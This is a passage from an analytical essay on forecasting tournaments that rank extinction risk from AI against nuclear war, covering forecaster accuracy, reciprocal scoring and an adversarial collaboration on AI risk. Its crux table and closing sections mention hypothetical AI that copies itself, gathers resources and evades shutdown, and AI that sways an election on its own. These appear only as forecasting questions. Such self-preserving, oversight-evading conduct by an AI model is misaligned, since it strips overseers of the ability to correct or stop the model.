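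### Why the spread might support it

Others conclude the opposite, that wide disagreement means nobody can rule out a high risk. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the people who say 37% are right, they should put the risk at 3.7% or more, even if they think it is practically zero otherwise. This is the reasoning behind the arithmetic mean, and it keeps AI first unless the high estimates for nuclear war deserve similar trust.

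The argument assumes that the high estimates have a real chance of being right. A high answer from someone who misunderstood the question is not evidence of greater danger. Most of the disagreement about AI is among low estimates, so the unusually wide spread does little to raise the expected risk.

A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. The essay answers that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify the probabilities they rely on. That is a view about who should bear the burden of proof in politics, and someone can accept it and still think AI is the most likely cause of extinction.

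### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

Both readings can be wrong because the spread of a group's answers doesn't measure how unsure each person is. In January 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. The next month, half of the respondents at the Summit on Existential Security gave median dates for AGI between about 2032 and 2037. The two questions weren't identical, but Kokotajlo's 80% range covered 168 years, while half of the group's median dates fell within about five.

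Conversely, ten people could each be certain of their answer and all disagree. The XPT's published intervals around its medians don't show which is the case, because they leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty, as a commenter on the institute's announcement points out.

Whether someone ranks AI above nuclear war depends on the ratio of their two estimates, so the spread in these ratios is what matters for the order of the risks. If pessimists give higher estimates for both risks, people's ratios can agree even when their estimates don't. The XPT's geometric means put the typical ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk at about six. If the answers followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with the pooled spreads for AI and nuclear war, about 65% of participants would rank AI above nuclear war with no correlation between their two estimates, 70% with a correlation of 0.5, and 77% with a correlation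 of 0.8. These figures are rough because the AI answers don't follow a bell curve very closely, but they suggest that AI's lead could be a majority view despite the enormous spread in estimates, with a sizeable minority who think nuclear war is more likely to end humanity.

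## Attempts to find out whose estimates deserve more weight

A wide spread of estimates would matter less if the more reliable forecasters were all at one end. Researchers have tried to identify them by scoring forecasts whose outcomes are now known, testing how well people predict each other's answers, and observing whether people with high or low estimates could persuade the other side.

### Forecasts that have come due

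The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is the first large check, and it scores 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute now counts 172 questions in the XPT, up from 59, presumably because it previously counted a question with several deadlines as one.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

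| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the superforecasters' probability. Those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress if the four were independent tests. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps little stronger than a single question would provide.

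The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. Their AI forecasts may therefore have been better partly because of a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

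Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both rules. The participants' median forecast did better than individual forecasters, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

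The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. The test rewarded predictions of no change, which should have favored people who think disaster unlikely, but they scored no better than people who were more worried. If accuracy is unrelated to people's estimates for both AI and nuclear war, giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters would leave both medians and their order roughly unchanged.

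The superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, but that doesn't refute their low figure for extinction from AI. The chance of extinction also depends on what a very capable system would do and whether people could stop it, and no resolved question tests either of those. When the institute told participants to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was still only 1%. LEAP's superforecasters had seen four more years of progress by 2026, and their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was barely above the XPT's.

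The scores do remove one reason for preferring the superforecasters' estimates. Superforecasters are given extra trust because of their record of accuracy, but in this tournament they were no more accurate than the experts overall and less accurate about AI. Someone who discounted the AI experts' 3% because superforecasters are usually more accurate should now discount it less.

The error could affect the ranking most for catastrophes, where the superforecasters put AI second. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, so underestimating the AI risk by a factor of two would be enough to reverse the order. They already ranked AI first for extinction, so correcting its risk upwards would only widen its lead.

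The largest gap in accuracy was between the participants and the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. These graduates scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. Their lower accuracy is a reason to give less weight to their tie between AI and nuclear war, as are the signs that many of them wouldn't give estimates below 1% or 2%.

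### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT's reciprocal scoring rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers to questions about distant dates. Researchers call this skill "intersubjective accuracy". In the version that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022, organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts another team's median answer. The teams learn within days how close they came.

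The method works only if forecasters do best by working out the truth and assuming that other thoughtful people will do the same. Forecasters could instead collude, or settle on some obvious number without thinking, so the organisers need rules that make this difficult. Karger and colleagues call the method a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard. They say the two agree closely on short-range questions, but they advise trusting the silver standard only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias or to predict real events.

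In the XPT, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates for every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. People who understand their peers may also understand the world, in which case the true risks are probably lower than the medians. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose estimate is far from the median will predict the median badly, whether or not that estimate is right.

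The scoring could also favour low predictions. Suppose the group's median is 1%. One person predicts 0.01%, which is a hundred times too low, and another predicts 3%, which is three times too high. Measured in percentage points, the first is out by 0.99 and the second by 2, so the first looks more accurate, even though the second is much closer on a logarithmic scale.

Even if the low estimates deserve more weight, applying it would change the level of the estimates more than the order of the risks. Giving more influence to people whose estimates are lower for every risk lowers every median, and AI loses first place only if its median falls by a much larger factor than the others. Among the superforecasters, the estimate for extinction from AI would have to fall by a factor five times as large as the one for nuclear war. One hint of an effect specific to AI is that the strongest believers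 in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, but the published result doesn't show how large the effect was for each risk.

### Eight weeks of argument

If one side had much better evidence, debate might move the other side towards it. Months of paid debate in the XPT changed few minds, so the institute tried again in a 2023 follow-up project with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

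The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions on which they disagreed. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

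The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was narrower than Ord's and covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either the human population below a million or world output below $1 trillion throughout. A comfortable life under the permanent control of machines wouldn't count.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously. Only one gave a reason closer to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered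 them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

The two sides agreed more closely on other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. Their medians were also similar, at 30% and 40%, for the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes, including extinction, the death of half of humanity and a collapse in people's well-being.

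Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI having as much power over humans as humans now have over other species was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Rodriguez found this alarming because she had assumed that sceptics expected people to make AI safe, but many of them seem to expect trouble at a later date.

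The thousand-year figures still don't show that AI ranks first, because a longer deadline gives every danger more time and the project didn't ask for a comparable total for nuclear war. The XPT's superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance by 2100. At a constant yearly rate, that would become about 41% over a thousand years, more than either group gave AI. This comparison is rough, because the outcomes differ and so do most of the people asked.

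### The questions most likely to change minds

The project's main task was to find cruxes, the organisers' term for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 questions. Participants forecast 33 of these, taking about ten minutes on each question, and four more, taking about an hour on each.

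A good crux has a real chance of happening and would change someone's risk estimate substantially if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, they will raise their estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 15.7%. Either outcome would be informative, even though the two revised estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 20%.

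The table shows each group's median answers to some of the most informative questions. For comparison, the groups' initial median estimates of AI risk were 25% and 0.1%.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: AI risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: AI risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
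| The XPT's median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI, acting on its own, sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

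The testers in the first row are METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body. The question in that row was the best one for bringing the two sides together, but the organisers expected its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The concerned group's median in that row does not show the larger changes by individuals.

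For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wouldn't have changed their estimates at all if alignment researchers became more optimistic. The concerned group would have given some weight to superforecasters, though much less than to alignment researchers.

Some familiar subjects of debate were poor cruxes. The median person in either group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year or if the US government required AI to be tested before release. Progress in AI's abilities mattered little too. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the sceptics' median would be 0.12%. This fits later events. AI reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad a decade before the superforecasters' median date, and LEAP's superforecasters still gave a low figure for catastrophe.

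The sceptics' small expected changes don't prove that they were stubborn. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't also believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%, because their present estimate would then have to be higher than 0.1%. Some answers were also unstable. The concerned group's median for AI risk if AI caused two disasters with growing death tolls was 37% in the ten-minute forecasts, but 17% in the longer forecast on much the same question.

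The institute doesn't appear to have announced an answer to any of these questions. LEAP provides some evidence on the second, from a different set of superforecasters. Their 2026 estimate of 2.4% was for catastrophe, so their estimate for extinction should be even lower, well below 5%.

Few of the possible answers would change AI's rank. The most reassuring one for the concerned group, a theoretical solution to alignment, would still leave their median at 2%, above the XPT general-risk experts' 0.7% for extinction from nuclear war. The sceptics' median would be 0.05%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear war, if company investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, but they gave such a fall only a 5% chance. Both comparisons rely on other people's estimates for nuclear war.

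### Why so few people moved

Some XPT participants blamed the format, saying that many people had lost energy after months of work by the time superforecasters and experts met, and that written comments were a poor way to explore a complicated disagreement. One wondered whether strong team identities had made people less willing to change their minds. The 2023 project removed many of these obstacles by using video calls, moderators and hourly pay, but the two sides still hardly changed their views.

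The two groups still disagreed even though they mostly understood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and most of the summaries matched what the other side had said for itself. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the project noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Karger told Rodriguez that he sees no evidence that people who had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject would have agreed after 1,000. But nobody has tried 1,000 hours, and some of the concerned participants spent only about 25.

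Karger and colleagues, writing about the XPT in 2025, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is consistent with their explanation, but someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would forecast the same way.

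Sceptics can fall into the same habit, though one commenter on the institute's account thinks AI safety researchers face more pressure. If they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%. The commenter would have taken the concerned side's case more seriously if the superforecasters had all moved to 1% or 2%. This is a reasonable worry about bias in the level of AI estimates, and it also applies to AI's rank, since AI safety researchers have no similar reason to exaggerate the risk of nuclear war.

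The organisers put more weight on differences in what people believed before they heard any arguments. The sceptics assumed slow change, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see a real system misbehave.

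People who start far apart can respond in the same way to the same evidence and still disagree. If a discovery is ten times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%, and someone who put it at 25% should raise it to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. Different starting points can't explain why both sides moved so little, however. The debate must have contained little that either side considered new evidence, which is plausible because most of the arguments had been public for years.

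Another commenter suggests that the concerned side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with history and must explain why that will happen, while people who expect more of the same can point to the record. The commenter who worried about bias replies that this may be unavoidable, but that long arguments about the future still usually turn out to be wrong. A third reader asks whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Nobody has tested this, and a test would help separate a general way of reasoning from special pleading. If people relax their standards only for AI, their estimates for AI are too high compared with their estimates for other risks, so their ranking of the risks is wrong as well as their estimate for AI.

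### What the answers in 2030 can settle

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, as do most of those from the 2023 project. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Others cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of American output that comes from software, and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. The results will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight, and whether those people see the risks between now and 2100 differently from the other participants.

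Questions that resolve by 2030 will test views about AI much better than views about nuclear war. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, the result will favour the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by nine to one. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. If no such attack happens, a forecaster who said 4% and one who said 1% will have almost the same score, and the result will favour the second by only about 3%. A ranking compares the two risks, but the 2030 results will probably provide a good deal of evidence about the speed of AI and almost none about the danger of nuclear war.

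Even the evidence about AI will mostly concern when capable systems arrive. The institute itself leaves open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its estimates for 2100. An answer to METR's question would be more useful than another benchmark score, because the question concerns how a system might escape control and the answer is one of the few results that would make the sceptics ten times as worried.

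Because the XPT's individual answers are public, researchers could already test the ranking more directly by comparing the accuracy of participants who put AI above nuclear war with that of participants who did the reverse. In its published comparisons, the institute looked at how high people's estimates were, not at how they ordered the risks. Differences in accuracy were so small after 38 questions, though, that the new comparison might show nothing until many more have resolved.
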